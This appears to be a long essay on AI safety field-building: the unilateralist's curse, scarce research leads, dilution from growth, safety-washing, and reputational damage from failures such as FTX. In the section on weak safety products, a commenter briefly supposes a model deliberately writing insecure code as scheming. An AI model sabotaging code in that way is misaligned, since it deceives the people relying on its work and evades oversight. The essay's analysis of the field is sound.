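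Even rational people will make many more mistakes if they can't talk to one another. Suppose that fifteen people each have a 75% chance of judging a project correctly, that good and bad projects are equally common, and that starting a bad project is as bad as missing a good one. If everyone acted on their own impression, at least one person would start the project 99% of the time when it was bad. The best rule they could all follow without communicating is for each person who likes the project to start it with a probability of about 15%. Someone would then start 43% of bad projects, and nobody would start 18% of good ones. If they shared their judgments and took a majority vote, they would be wrong only about 2% of the time.

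Most people don't correct for it properly, either. *Cursed Rationalizability* (2026) gives results from a 1994 laboratory experiment by Holt and Sherman, in which people bid for an item of uncertain value. When winning was bad news about the item's value, the average bid was 3.78, although perfectly rational people would have bid about 3. When winning was good news, people bid too little, averaging 0.74 instead of about 1. When winning was neither good nor bad news, the average bid of 2.03 was almost exactly right, so people evidently had trouble only when they had to consider what winning implied.

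Lewis, Allen and colleagues (2024), in *It Only Takes One*, tested the unilateralist's curse in eight experiments with 1,518 people. AI researchers, elected policymakers, doctors, lawyers and judges responded to imaginary scenarios, while members of the public played games for money. People often acted when their own information made acting look only slightly better than not acting, even though others might have known more. But they also disliked being solely responsible for a bad outcome, which sometimes stopped them from doing things that looked worthwhile. Overall, they acted alone too often, but the fear of responsibility reduced the problem when few people could act and they knew the stakes were high.

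In *Unilateralist*, Baldava built a simulation from the results of a game in which a group opened box A unless at least one member chose to open box B. Each member got a private clue about which box held the prize. By his approximation, when the prize was one cent, people in a group of three chose box B when they were about 76% sure it was right, close to the best cutoff of about 75%. In a group of 40, the best cutoff was about 96%, but people hardly adjusted for the group's size and still chose box B when they were about 77% sure.

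These experiments are the best evidence that the curse affects real people, including the sort who work on AI. But founding an organization is very different from taking part in an experiment. A founder spends months on the decision, hears objections from friends and funders, and has to live with the consequences. This should weaken the curse, though founders are also people who chose to go ahead when most others didn't.

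### Is the curse mostly good?

Bostrom and colleagues admit that history doesn't clearly favor conformity. Many important advances came from people who defied nearly everyone around them. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, which revealed how badly the Vietnam War was going for the United States, although most officials with access to them presumably thought leaking them was wrong. If he had followed the result of an imagined vote among those officials, he would have kept the papers secret.

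They reply that people may remember the mavericks who succeeded and forget a larger number who did damage. Alternatively, past societies may have been so hostile to independent action that the curse helped by offsetting that hostility, bringing the amount of independent action closer to the right level.

Hornbein (2020) took this admission much further in *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*. He argued that people face enormous pressure to conform, including loyalty to their friends and the risk of losing money and promotions, and that a principle of conformity would only add to it. His heroes include Harriet Tubman and Ignaz Semmelweis, the doctor who told his colleagues to wash their hands. He thought the benefits of acting alone far outweigh the costs in most areas. In dangerous areas such as weapons, he argued, people already understand the possible harms, so anyone who opposes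 a project should explain what specific damage it would do.

One reader replied that these examples don't fit the theory. The curse is about people who want the same things but disagree about how to get them. Galileo and the Catholic Church had different values, and many of the officials who kept the Pentagon Papers secret had been involved in what the papers revealed. Founders of AI safety organizations mostly share a goal, so the curse applies better to them than to Galileo. Other readers thought that new technologies had made mistakes more permanent, though one pointed out that people in every age could have said the same.

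Hornbein's demand for specifics is fair. Any project might do harm, so saying that one might doesn't help a funder tell a reckless lobbying campaign from a useful one. But a founder may be unable to see the specific harm because they are the one who has underestimated it. Consulting others is most valuable when they can name a danger the founder has missed.

How much the curse matters also depends on how cautious people in AI safety already are. If Ryan Kidd is right that the field mostly attracts skeptical, careful people, some good projects may never start, and telling everyone to be more cautious would make this worse. But new programs and donors are recruiting people who are more comfortable with risk, and who may feel less of the pressure Hornbein describes.

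Too much deference creates the reverse problem, because when every member of a group can block a project, the most pessimistic member decides. For example, any permanent member of the United Nations Security Council can veto a resolution that all the others support. Suppose a founder has a good project, with a value of +1, and promises to drop it if any of ten advisers thinks it would do harm. If the advisers are as fallible as the people in the original model, the founder will drop it 82% of the time. 80,000 Hours advises people to consult others before acting alone in a sensitive area, but a founder can do that without giving each of them a veto.

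## Do new organizations take senior people away from better uses?

A project that every adviser approves of can still do harm by taking people away from something better. The value of what they would otherwise have done is the project's opportunity cost. AI safety has few people who can set a research direction, manage a team and win funders' trust. A new organization needs at least one of them, who will then spend part of each week on hiring, fundraising and administration. The fragmentation argument against founding more organizations is that spreading these people across many small groups may leave them less time for the work itself.

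Recent hiring surveys suggest that senior people are scarce. Whether new organizations make the shortage worse depends on where their leaders come from and how well previous employers were using those leaders.

### What founding does to supervision

Suppose three research leads at an established organization can each supervise five junior researchers, or 15 in all. If they leave to start their own organization, and founding it takes 40% of their time, they can supervise only nine.

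The split still adds two juniors if their old employer would have paid for only seven, but it loses three if the employer would have paid for 12. The new organization therefore helps only if the old one would have funded fewer than nine juniors, or if the new work is better directed. Each of the nine would have to accomplish a third more to make up for losing three people out of 12.

Founding also gets less demanding with time. If it takes 40% of the leads' time in the first year and 10% after that, they can supervise nine people in the first year and an average of 13.5 in each later year. Over three years this comes to 36 years of supervised work, the same as the old employer would have provided with 12 places. If the new organization survives a fourth year, its total will be higher than the old employer's. If it closes after one year, the field has lost three years of supervised work.

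A founder program could take over some of the legal work and fundraising. If that cut the first-year burden from 40% to 20%, the leads could supervise 12 people from the start. But the program's own staff and mentors are often experienced people like the leads, so the program takes them away from other work too.

### Where is the shortage?

At the end of 2025, MATS interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders. They said there were plenty of talented junior researchers but too few senior people to supervise them. Even organizations with money to hire could take on only so many juniors before mentoring got worse. They therefore looked for people who needed little supervision, and relied heavily on recommendations from trusted colleagues because they couldn't risk a bad hire.

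Other employers want similar people. BlueDot's *We asked 10+ AI safety orgs about their hiring needs* reports that the organizations interviewed had the most difficulty finding people who could lead work independently and cared deeply about the risks of AI. *What 38 AI Safety Hiring Managers Told Us They're Looking For* (Barnes, 2025) lists chiefs of staff and people with policy experience among the hardest to find. But one to three years of relevant experience was often enough for a policy role, so some of these scarce people don't need to be senior.

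Job advertisements also suggest that senior staff are in demand. AIS Hiring Snapshot's *The entry-level cliff in AI safety hiring* (2026) counted 69 openings at eight organizations in June. Only 6% were open to people early in their careers, while 46% had explicitly senior titles. The sample is small, and organizations fill many senior positions without advertising them.

The number of junior people is growing quickly. Zurek (2026), in *Talent Constraints in AI Safety*, expects research fellowships to produce 2,000 to 2,500 graduates in 2026. McAleese (2025), in *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025*, estimated that about 1,100 people worked full-time in the field, up from 400 in 2022. If even half of the 2026 fellows are new to the field and want to stay, they could nearly double its size in a year. MATS places most of its alumni in safety jobs, but Zurek suspects that less prestigious programs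 do worse, and the data on them are poor.

McAleese's count also shows how fragmented the field already is. He found 67 active technical groups with 604 staff, an average of nine each, and more than half had five people or fewer. The number of groups had been growing by 24% a year and staff by 21%, so the average group was getting slightly smaller. However, some of the groups are university teams whose hosts handle payroll and legal work, and McAleese admits he missed people. He listed ten technical staff at one Berkeley research center, but a member of the center said it had about 18.

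None of this shows that founders in particular are scarce. Zurek looked for solid evidence that they are and found only anecdotes and reasoning from vague information. She guesses that a few tens of AI safety organizations start each year, that fewer survive, and that perhaps only a few have much impact. There may be enough potential founders but too little support for them. She also warns that much of the published information about hiring comes from a handful of sources, especially MATS and Coefficient Giving, which both want more organizations.

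The funder Coefficient Giving thinks many people now at the leading AI companies could do more good by starting their own projects. It expects to commit over $1 billion to technical AI safety, security and field-building in 2026, and says there are more promising projects than people to work on them. People who already work on safety at those companies would have to leave that work behind. But a capable manager who left a team that makes chatbots more profitable would add to the number of leaders working on safety.

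Luke Muehlhauser, who makes AI governance grants at Coefficient Giving, agreed in *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* (lukeprog, 2026) that founders were scarce, but said his colleagues could find more by spending more time looking. He added that much of their success had come from people outside their own networks. This is the best reply to the fragmentation argument, because it implies that funders can increase the number of leaders.

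Helping to start organizations does, however, take up the time of grantmakers, who are also senior people. Muehlhauser said that finding a founder and helping to create an organization takes far more staff time per dollar than responding to applications. Zurek cites an estimate that only 30 to 60 people in the world make AI safety grants. In a comment on Muehlhauser's post, Marcus Abramovitch doubted that the field needed many more of them. He estimated that the field had about 1,400 people and about 50 grantmakers, or 28 people per grantmaker, and wondered whether some grantmakers should be doing direct work instead. One of Muehlhauser's colleagues replied that 1,400 was probably too low and that the ratio didn't account for how much work it takes to create a project from nothing.

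### Could existing organizations grow instead?

Marius Hobbhahn argued in *There should be more AI safety orgs* that starting new groups meant giving up very little, even if more than half of them failed. He thought existing organizations were growing too slowly, so he expected that many of a new group's staff would otherwise have contributed nothing to safety. In his view, if the group failed or a large AI company hired them away with better pay, they could still use what they had learned in their next jobs.

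This argument is convincing for a junior researcher whom every existing organization has rejected, but less so for the lead who would supervise that researcher, because the lead could probably get a job anywhere. And even if people can move on after an organization fails, they have still lost the year they spent on it.

Hobbhahn answered that people become senior by doing senior work. He knew many people without leadership experience who he thought could direct three to ten others, and he expected them to grow into the job after some early mistakes. They could spend their first year repeating or extending other people's research. He also pointed out that many capable mentors worked at large AI companies, where they had little reason to train newcomers. On this view, founding organizations creates research leads as well as using them up. In the supervision example, it would add a fourth lead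 who can handle three juniors at first and five later. Nobody has published figures on how often people grow into leadership this way.

He recommended that two to five people try working together for about six months before committing to anything permanent. If they disband, they lose much less than the founders of a registered organization with an office and a dozen employees would.

Growth is difficult for existing organizations too, partly because larger groups are harder to manage. In MATS's interviews for a 2024 report, technical groups with fewer than ten staff mostly wanted researchers and engineers, but those with 10 to 30 had an even stronger preference for people who could manage and support research. Some larger organizations told MATS in 2025 that they could have supervised more people, but internal limits on headcount kept them from hiring. One reader of Hobbhahn's essay saw signs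 of the same problem across industry, where companies often push staff to work long hours instead of hiring more people for shorter ones.

An established organization that doubles its staff can end up with too few senior people to train and manage the rest, just as a new one does. 80,000 Hours warns that newcomers need training and management, which are often in short supply, and that rapid growth is hard to undo because undoing it means firing people. Redwood Research tried to grow fairly quickly in its early years and then decided to shrink.

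But some organizations are now growing much faster than Hobbhahn thought they could. Coefficient Giving's grantmakers recently recommended more than $70 million over two years for Redwood to expand, and $68 million over three years for Epoch AI, which is roughly tripling its capacity. Kairos, which supports university groups and other ways into the field, says it doubled in size in six months and plans to double again in the next six. An organization that doubled every six months would be 16 times as large after two years, while Hobbhahn wanted the field to grow tenfold in that time. Kairos started small, and few organizations could keep up that pace. Still, the premise that existing groups can't absorb people is weaker in 2026 than in 2023, at least for groups that funders like.

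Even then, the next hire at a large organization may do less good there than somewhere else. *The case for AI safety capacity-building work*, by a member of Coefficient Giving's staff, argues that many of the people Apollo, Redwood, METR and similar groups are now hiring would have more impact if they founded or joined organizations that bring others into the field. If a researcher makes an existing team 2% more productive but could start a training program that produces five good researchers a year, the program is probably the better choice. The argument depends on those five people finding someone to supervise them, and the hiring surveys suggest that supervisors are hard to find. A program that trained managers or experienced professionals would avoid this problem.

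A commenter named Buhl, who had done some incubator work, came away thinking that it is usually more effective to found one organization yourself than to get other people to found a couple, partly because it is hard to find someone talented enough who isn't already doing something equally good. This is a rule of thumb from one person's experience, but it describes an opportunity cost that people running a founder program can easily overlook, which is the job that a founder left or turned down to join.

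### New teams inside established organizations

One way to reduce the time that leads spend on administration is to start new teams without starting new organizations, so that the teams can share an office, a finance department and a fundraiser. In the supervision example, three leads who spent only 10% of their time setting up a team could supervise 13 or 14 juniors in the first year instead of nine. The reader of Hobbhahn's essay who wanted to start teams this way was mainly worried about leaks, accidental capabilities research, conflicts between groups and people acting on their own.

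Resolution, a nonprofit that launched in 2026, is trying something like this on a large scale. It combines researchers from Timaeus, a small alignment group, with members of the alignment team at the UK's AI Security Institute, and aims to have 40 to 80 full-time staff within two years. A handful of research directors will have substantial control over the direction, culture and hiring of their areas, and will report to Geoffrey Irving, who was the institute's chief scientist. Coefficient Giving approved $160 million for Resolution, which is the funder's largest AI safety grant.

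The founders give several reasons for building one large organization. A single group can pay once for the strong security that AI companies may require before sharing their best models, and can raise money for large-scale automated research more easily than several small groups could. They also expect work in one area of theory to solve problems in others. If superintelligence is three years away, separate groups that share ideas every six months will do so only about six times before it arrives, while people in the same building can share ideas every day.

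But Resolution is also a new organization that needs senior people. Its founders acknowledge that there are too few experienced researchers to start new groups, and that Resolution may worsen this shortage by recruiting them. It doesn't plan to hire anyone who still needs substantial mentoring, so it may also reduce opportunities for junior researchers. The founders call this unwelcome and want to support smaller groups, perhaps eventually with grants.

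They also considered joining an AI company, which would have given them better access to models, but decided against it. If they find that alignment is harder than the companies hope, they want to be free to say so loudly. They also feared being drawn into the same few kinds of experiment as everyone else there. These are good reasons to stay outside an AI company, but they apply less to joining another independent nonprofit. A founder whose idea fits an existing group's mission should have to explain what a separate organization would add.

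80,000 Hours generally suggests working in a field for at least one to three years before leading a high-stakes project, preferably starting at an established organization that provides supervision. This delays some founders, but it also gives them time to learn to manage people and to find out whether an existing organization is already working on their idea.

### Diverted money and discouraged rivals

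Besides senior staff, new organizations compete for money, publicity and other employees. 80,000 Hours warns that a project can do good directly and still be counterproductive if these resources would otherwise have gone to something better. This is most likely when the founder is an unusually good salesperson or exaggerates the project's impact, and when donors and job applicants can't tell which projects are best. It matters less when the founder brings in resources that nobody would otherwise have used for good.

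A charming founder might persuade a donor to give $500,000 to a group that does half as much good per dollar as the donor's second choice. The group would have real achievements, but the world would have been better off without it. With so much new philanthropic money on the way, this is probably a smaller danger than it was in 2023, when safety groups were short of funds. Semafor's *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* reports that Coefficient Giving alone is on track to give away $2 billion this year across all its causes. It is easier for a donor to find another $500,000 than for a group to replace its only good manager after losing them to a rival.

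Announcing a project can also crowd out a better team, which drops its plan because it thinks someone else has the problem covered. This harm can occur before the project has spent anything. 80,000 Hours believes that it delayed others in the effective altruism community from starting a similar project when it said it would research how to do the most good with a career. It has also heard from people who decided not to start a local group because one already existed, but the existing group then became inactive.

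The danger that a new organization will discourage a better one depends on how many serious teams might attempt the same project. In *Help us find founders for new AI safety projects* (2025), Muehlhauser wrote that perhaps most helpful activities had no significant project behind them, because funders received no promising applications. In those areas a founder has few rivals to discourage. But for some kinds of organization, there may be room for only one. For example, Muehlhauser wanted someone to start a highly credible scorecard of AI companies. If a weak team announced one first, a stronger team might not bother, and companies might learn to ignore scorecards.

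80,000 Hours also warns against the opposite mistake, where qualified people notice a gap but do nothing because they assume that someone better will fill it. It advises people to ask around before announcing anything, and to consider merging with anyone who has a similar plan. Founder programs are well placed to help because they see many applications at once and can introduce applicants who would otherwise compete. They could also publicly mark a problem as open again when a team gives up on it.

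### Why too many people may try

Even well-informed people who want to do good can, as a group, make too many attempts. The reason is clearest for people who change careers to work on AI safety.

Suppose that ten jobs open each year and employers always hire the ten best applicants. An average applicant would do 1 unit of good in one of the jobs. Most are close to average or below it, but some are several times better (their quality follows an exponential distribution). Each failed attempt costs 0.1 units, perhaps because the applicant lives on savings for six months and stops donating to charity. With *N* applicants, the last one to join adds, on average:

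gain from one more applicant = 10/*N*

The gain shrinks as *N* grows because the newcomer is less likely to be hired. With 100 applicants, the gain falls to 0.1, which equals the loss from a failed attempt. Beyond that, the field loses more than it gains from each additional applicant.

Applicants are likely to see it differently. With 100 of them, the ten who get jobs do about 3.3 units of good each, so an applicant with a one-in-ten chance might value the attempt at 0.33 units, more than three times the good lost by making it. But if that applicant hadn't tried, the employer would have hired someone almost as good. If people count all the good they would do in the job and ignore the person they displace, they will keep applying until there are about 480 applicants. By then, the losses from failed attempts will cancel nearly all the good that the ten hires do.

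More attempts are worthwhile if a few people are far better than everyone else. If the average stays the same but talent follows a distribution with more extreme values (Pareto with an exponent of 2), the best number of applicants rises from 100 to about 240, and the number who would want to apply rises to about 975. People who particularly want to do the work themselves, not just see it done, would apply at even worse odds.

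Someone would need to know how many attempts to change careers fail, how much time and money they take, and how much better the people hired are than the runners-up to judge whether too many people are trying. Employers and training programs have some of this information but rarely publish it. The organizations that encourage people to change careers don't bear the losses from failed attempts, and they can mistake a large number of applicants for success.

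The model doesn't fully apply to founders, because they create jobs instead of competing for a fixed number. If funders have more money than good proposals, one founder's grant needn't take money from another. Impact also probably varies more between organizations than between employees, which justifies more attempts. But founders compete for the same managers, mentors and experienced researchers, and a failed organization can occupy several people for years. A founder may also count everything the organization achieves without subtracting what its staff would have done elsewhere. An incubator makes the same mistake if it measures its success by the number of organizations it starts.

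### Do AI agents make senior people less scarce?

AI agents can now do much of the work that small organizations used to hire juniors for. The people MATS interviewed in late 2025 expected this to make senior people more valuable. Experienced engineers noticed when an agent had designed a program badly and told it what to fix, while junior engineers often accepted code that someone later had to rewrite. The organizations expected that within two to five years they would need fewer juniors to carry out technical work and more people with good judgement about what to work on.

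If they are right, the lead in the supervision example might direct two juniors and many agents instead of five juniors, and 40% of the lead's time would be worth even more than it is now. But agents could also shorten the founding work by keeping accounts, drafting grant applications and preparing contracts. Cutting that work from 40% to 20% of the lead's time would help as much as the founder program did earlier.

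Agents seem less useful for the parts of founding that depend on trust. Zurek notes that training program staff are usually very skeptical of letting AI review applications, except perhaps to reject the most obviously unsuitable ones. Funders and employers also rely on personal recommendations, which an agent can't supply for a founder nobody knows.

Resolution is betting that automation favors large organizations, because automated research requires a lot of engineering, security and computing power. Its founders point to the rapid improvement in coding agents since late 2025 and to recent AI results in mathematics. They still think the best human researchers are better than AI at choosing which theorems to prove and which experiments to run, and they plan to collect examples of this judgement so that models can learn it. If models do learn it, good research leaders will be less scarce,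 and the case against spreading them across many organizations will be much weaker.

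## Do weak or failed organizations damage the rest of the field?

Even if AI makes good research leaders less scarce, founder programs and funders will still have to choose which ones to back. If they choose badly, AI safety could fill up with groups that do mediocre work, and people who rely on that work could be harmed. Some groups will also fail, a few publicly enough to embarrass the rest of the field. Most of the evidence about the groups' quality is the judgement of people inside the field. The best-known case of reputational damage is the collapse of FTX, which donated to AI safety groups but was not one itself.

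### What founder programs reward

In his reply to Catalyze Impact, Joe also argued that new organizations are likely to do mostly familiar work, because the parts of AI safety with the most jobs are also where the most people have useful skills. Most would-be founders therefore propose work that others are already doing. Someone with a strange new approach may need months to work out how to explain it clearly to a funder, and Joe wanted programs to spend heavily on helping such people.

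Programs can also mistake a fast team for one working on an important problem. Over three months, mentors can see whether a team meets deadlines and finishes experiments, but they can't easily see whether the experiments matter. A team that works three times as fast as its rival on a problem a tenth as important does 30% as much good. The faster team could move to a better problem later, but Joe thought organizations rarely do this unless their founders intended to from the start.

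Ordinary startups learn from their customers whether they are useful. A commenter on *AI safety undervalues founders* pointed out that safety nonprofits get most of their feedback from funders, AI companies and whatever carries prestige in the San Francisco Bay Area. The commenter expected people who mainly want to build large teams to do whatever pleases that audience, and was more hopeful about researchers who reluctantly start an organization because they see more necessary work than they can do themselves.

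Another commenter thought that circulating a pitch and asking experienced people for feedback would mostly lead to a fifth evaluation company or a fourth interpretability lab. A neglected problem is usually one that experienced people haven't noticed, so they can't point a founder toward it. Ryan Kidd replied that only three or four decent-sized groups were evaluating many large, constantly changing models, and that he would be happy to see the number double. He may be right about evaluations, but more evaluation groups won't help a program find problems nobody has noticed.

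Joe also thought it much better to build a great organization slowly than a mediocre one quickly. The same people could often do either, so a mediocre organization can deprive the field of the great one they would have built. He blamed the expectation that founders should have a concrete plan within a few months. Marius Hobbhahn had reassured founders that they could spend their first year on other people's research ideas. Joe objected that this left out the option of spending the year trying to understand the problem and come up with new approaches.

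Founders will take that option only if their funding allows them to find nothing at first. A team with six months of funding to explore may have to close when its first idea fails, so it has good reason to pick something safe. Joe thought two years of guaranteed money was a more realistic minimum. A funder could promise that money to the founders and give the organization a shorter grant, so that the founders would still have an income if the organization closed.

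BlueDot's largest grant to a new pair of founders is $200,000. Spread over two years, it would pay each founder $50,000 a year and leave nothing for computing or staff. On the same budget, a funder can support only a quarter as many teams for two years as for six months. Joe's figure is a judgement, and nobody has compared what teams produce with two years of funding and with six months.

Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher and MATS mentor, thinks most attempts to found interpretability organizations are doomed. Founders must make hard judgements with nobody to defer to, and they often get no clear sign when they are wrong. Kidd replied that a healthy startup ecosystem always contains many doomed startups. His reply is a good one if doomed groups only waste money, but some people think they also make the better groups worse.

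### Does growth dilute the field?

Dilution is a fall in the average quality of a field's people, organizations or work as the field grows. An influential 2022 memo argued on these grounds against "mass movement building" in AI safety, and Kidd lists it among the reasons the field became wary of growth.

By May 2023, critics had similar complaints about training programs. According to MATS, they said the programs were producing more would-be researchers than there were jobs, pushing some people into capabilities work, and bringing in newcomers who were naive or simply deferred to others. MATS called these real concerns. It paid participants much less than an industry internship would, partly to deter people who only wanted a career in AI. It also required participants, a month into the in-person program, to write down which danger they hoped to reduce and how their project would help.

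In *AI safety undervalues founders*, Kidd said more bluntly that he didn't really understand the worry. He argued that if outreach attracts weak candidates, later programs and grantmakers can turn them away, forums can make their posts less visible, and funders can slow the field's growth as a last resort. He also doubted that the average quality of people in the field would fall, since most smart people don't work on AI safety yet. Even if it did, he expected a larger field to achieve more in total.

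Suppose that 100 researchers do an average of 10 units of good a year, and 100 newcomers do an average of 4. The average falls from 10 to 7, but the total rises from 1,000 to 1,400. To cancel the gain, the newcomers would have to make the original researchers 40% less productive. This seems unlikely if the original researchers are all about equally good. But if the ten best produce 50 units each, half of the original total, the gain would disappear if eight of them left.

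Some critics think a field's growth can put off talented people. One commenter suspected that the best researchers care more about a field's concentration of talent than about its size. 80,000 Hours warns that a promising student's first encounter with a young field may be a mediocre paper. It compares a field to a CV, on which five papers in top journals look more impressive alone than beside ten unpublishable ones.

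The speed of growth may matter more than the final size. The same commenter brought up "Eternal September," early internet users' name for the period when newcomers began arriving faster than anyone could teach them the local customs. If nobody leaves, a field that grows by a quarter in a year ends up with 20% newcomers, while one that triples ends up with two-thirds. Technical AI safety groups had recently been growing slowly enough for experienced people to stay in the majority, but the thousands of people finishing fellowships in 2026 could change that.

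Oliver Habryka doubted that later programs could filter people as easily as Kidd hoped. He argued that people who want a field's money and status but don't meet its standards will try to look as though they do, and some will try to lower the standards. He thinks this has happened at elite universities, where a broader membership has pushed for easier admissions and higher grades.

A filter also admits a weaker group when the applicant pool gets worse, even if every applicant is honest. Suppose a program has 1,000 applicants, 100 of them strong, and its tests pass 80% of the strong applicants and 10% of the weak ones. It admits 80 strong people and 90 weak ones, so 47% of the group is strong. An outreach campaign brings in another 2,000 applicants, 40 of them strong. The same tests now admit 112 strong people and 286 weak ones. The strong share falls to 28%, even though the program looks more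 selective because its acceptance rate has dropped from 17% to 13%. The campaign adds 32 strong people, which would support Kidd's view, but also 196 weak ones, which would support Habryka's.

Kidd and Habryka disagreed about MATS in much this way. MATS accepted 33% of applicants in summer 2022 and 4.3% in summer 2025, but for the reason in the example, the falling rate can't show whether participants got better. Kidd said MATS's standards had risen with every program, and cited coding tests, mentors' ratings and the jobs participants later got. Habryka thought it obvious that the typical participant had become worse, and claimed that half of them couldn't really explain why AI might be an existential risk. Kidd said this was wrong. He agreed that ratings had risen partly because more mentors now wanted people good at running experiments, whether or not they knew much about AI safety strategy.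 Kidd considered that change an improvement, but Habryka didn't.

Someone who had attended both the fourth and the eighth MATS programs guessed that quality had gone down slightly. The earlier program had more very impressive people, but also more very incompetent ones. Another reader suggested a fairly innocent explanation: the first programs drew on people who had cared about AI safety for years, and most of them had already taken part.

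Kidd also observed that the leading AI companies had been doubling or tripling in size each year, apparently without worrying about dilution. Cleo Nardo replied that these companies can select staff more easily, partly because they have less need for people who share a mission. A company can test whether an engineer knows how to build a faster chatbot, but a safety group also has to guess whether a researcher will stay with an important problem when an easier one would bring more praise, and commitment is easier to fake than working code. Kidd answered that Anthropic, at least, does prefer people who share its mission and struggles to find them.

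The risk of dilution can even be a reason to found more organizations. Kidd (2023) argued in *Parallelizing AI alignment research* that research groups should stay small, because a group that outgrows its managers loses its focus. He thought Redwood Research had shrunk partly because it couldn't hire or train enough managers. If the field is going to grow anyway, several small groups might keep their standards better than one large one. But each would need one of the field's scarce research leads.

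### When weak safety work makes people less careful

Researchers can ignore a weak paper, but a weak safety product can be dangerous because its buyers take more risks. Suppose a hospital lets AI agents carry out 1,000 risky tasks a year, and 1% go wrong, causing ten accidents. The hospital buys software that supposedly catches 95% of mistakes, and feels safe giving the agents 10,000 tasks. It expects five accidents. If the software catches only half of the mistakes, there will be 50. The software would have to catch 90% to keep the number of accidents at ten.

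Buyers have relied too much on other kinds of safety technology. Evolv Technologies sold AI-powered weapon scanners to schools. In 2024, the US Federal Trade Commission accused Evolv of exaggerating what the scanners could do, and cited a school where a student carried a seven-inch knife through a scanner undetected and stabbed another student. Evolv settled the case. There is no equally well-documented case involving an AI safety startup, though most of these startups' products are only a few years old.

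A company can also safety-wash without making false claims about how well its product works. Habryka imagined a startup that builds an environment where models practice navigating Wikipedia, and calls this safety work because the models will make up fewer facts. He would call it an ordinary improvement in capabilities. He thought encouraging young people to start AI safety organizations would, by default, produce such companies.

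One commenter defended some of these products by arguing that current models often write insecure code out of carelessness, so when a model does it, nobody can tell whether it is scheming. If training made careless mistakes rare, deliberate ones would stand out. The commenter admitted that such training could also make AI companies look more competent and less reckless than they are, and prevent some of the small accidents that would have warned people of the danger.

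Critics make a similar charge against much larger efforts. *What just happened?* argues that alignment researchers helped the three leading AI companies push toward general AI in the name of safety. Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?* (2025) reports concerns that companies could use the work of safety advocates as cover for building increasingly powerful models. If officials come to think of "AI safety" as a marketing phrase, even groups with good evidence will find it harder to get their attention.

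### Why one group's mistakes reflect on others

Most people know very little about any given field, so they judge it by the few examples they can remember. 80,000 Hours notes that scandals and strange stories are more memorable than ordinary failures, and that journalists often draw on what earlier journalists wrote. First impressions can also last a long time. When 80,000 Hours was new, it got some easy publicity for the idea of taking a well-paid job in order to donate to charity. Many people still think this is its main advice, although it has said several times that most people shouldn't do it.

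A founder can also do damage in private. If someone pitches a half-formed idea to every wealthy donor who might be interested and can't answer basic objections, those donors may refuse to meet the next person with a similar idea, even if that person has good answers.

Suppose, for illustration, that each organization has a 1% chance of a scandal each year. The yearly chance of at least one scandal in the field is then 49% with the 67 technical groups McAleese counted, and 78% with the roughly 150 organizations Kidd knew of. If outsiders judge the field by the worst group they have heard of, every new organization makes a bad reputation a little more likely. If they judged it by the average of all its groups, growth wouldn't hurt its reputation, because there would be more scandals but each would count for less.

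Real audiences fall somewhere between judging each organization separately and judging the field as a whole. An official who has worked with a dozen AI safety groups can tell them apart, but a donor who has heard of only two may not. 80,000 Hours thinks one member's failure does much less damage to a large, established field; for example, people don't usually give up on medicine when a doctor commits a crime.

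### What the collapse of FTX did

Sam Bankman-Fried said he was earning money from his cryptocurrency exchange, FTX, to give it away. His foundation's Future Fund quickly became a major donor to AI safety and related causes, and had committed about $132 million across all of them by the end of June 2022. On November 10 of that year, the fund's staff resigned, warning that it would probably be unable to pay many of the grants it had promised. FTX filed for bankruptcy the next day, and a jury later found Bankman-Fried guilty of fraud.

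Groups that had already received their money could lose it too, because a bankrupt company can try to recover recent payments for its creditors. FTX investigated $6.5 million it had paid to the Center for AI Safety, according to press coverage linked in the episode notes to Into AI Safety's *Scaling AI Safety Through Mentorship w/ Dr. Ryan Kidd*. Effective Ventures, then the parent organization of 80,000 Hours, agreed to return about $26.8 million.

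The damage to the field's reputation is harder to measure. 80,000 Hours calls FTX's collapse a huge setback for the reputation of every area Bankman-Fried claimed to want to help. Leicht, in *Don't Build An AI Safety Movement*, also thinks it hit AI safety hard, but neither source gives data. The field nearly tripled in size over the next three years, so the damage didn't stop people from joining. But OpenAI released ChatGPT less than three weeks after FTX's bankruptcy, and the resulting surge of interest in AI may have made up for supporters the field lost.

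FTX's collapse hurt so many others because the company was rich, famous and fraudulent, and because they depended on its money. A six-person research group that runs out of funding has none of these features, so FTX is a poor guide to what happens when a safety startup fails. The case is a better argument against relying on a single donor, which is relevant to founder programs that send all their graduates to the same few funders.

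### Quiet closures and public scandals

80,000 Hours expects a low-profile project to get little attention if it fails. In its own early years, 80,000 Hours made several classic mistakes, such as hiring too quickly and advertising its work before it had something people wanted. It says most of these only slowed it down.

Quiet failures are also hard to count. For example, MATS's count of the startups its alumni had co-founded left out any that had closed. If Hobbhahn was right that more than half of new groups might fail, dozens could close without outsiders hearing of them.

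Even the closure of a well-known organization may do little visible damage to the field. In April 2024, Oxford University closed the Future of Humanity Institute, where Nick Bostrom and others had done much of the early work on the dangers of advanced AI. Oxford's philosophy faculty had frozen the institute's hiring and fundraising in 2020. The closure was a loss, but other organizations were already continuing much of the institute's work, and the field kept growing.

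Conflict and violence are more likely to hurt other organizations. 80,000 Hours warns that personal disputes can reduce trust across a whole field and make recruitment harder, because people don't want to join a field where everyone is fighting. In November 2025, OpenAI locked down its San Francisco offices over an alleged threat from an activist. Transformer wrote that the activist was reportedly a senior member of Stop AI, a group that opposes building superintelligence. Stop AI and another protest group, PauseAI, condemned violence. Safety groups had to do so again after the 2026 attack that Transformer described.

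Researchers who study protest movements have found that radicals can help or hurt moderate groups with similar aims. Members of Insulate Britain blocked major roads to demand better home insulation. The public disliked them for it, but Social Change Lab, a research group, credits them with making insulation a much more prominent issue and so helping moderate groups win policy changes. Leicht accepts that this can happen, but only if people see the moderates as clearly separate from the radicals. He doubts people would see them that way if both had the same funders.

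There are no figures on whether other safety groups lost money, staff or votes because of the threat to OpenAI or the 2026 attack. Some of the harm would be hard to detect anyway. For example, an official who becomes nervous about activists may just stop answering safety groups' emails.

### How opponents use the field's connections

Opponents can attack AI safety groups even when none has failed. In 2024, some venture capital firms spread a rumor that SB 1047, an AI safety bill in California, would send startup founders to jail. The Brookings Institution called the rumor one of many misrepresentations of the bill (Zeff, 2025, *Silicon Valley spooks the AI safety advocates*). The governor vetoed the bill.

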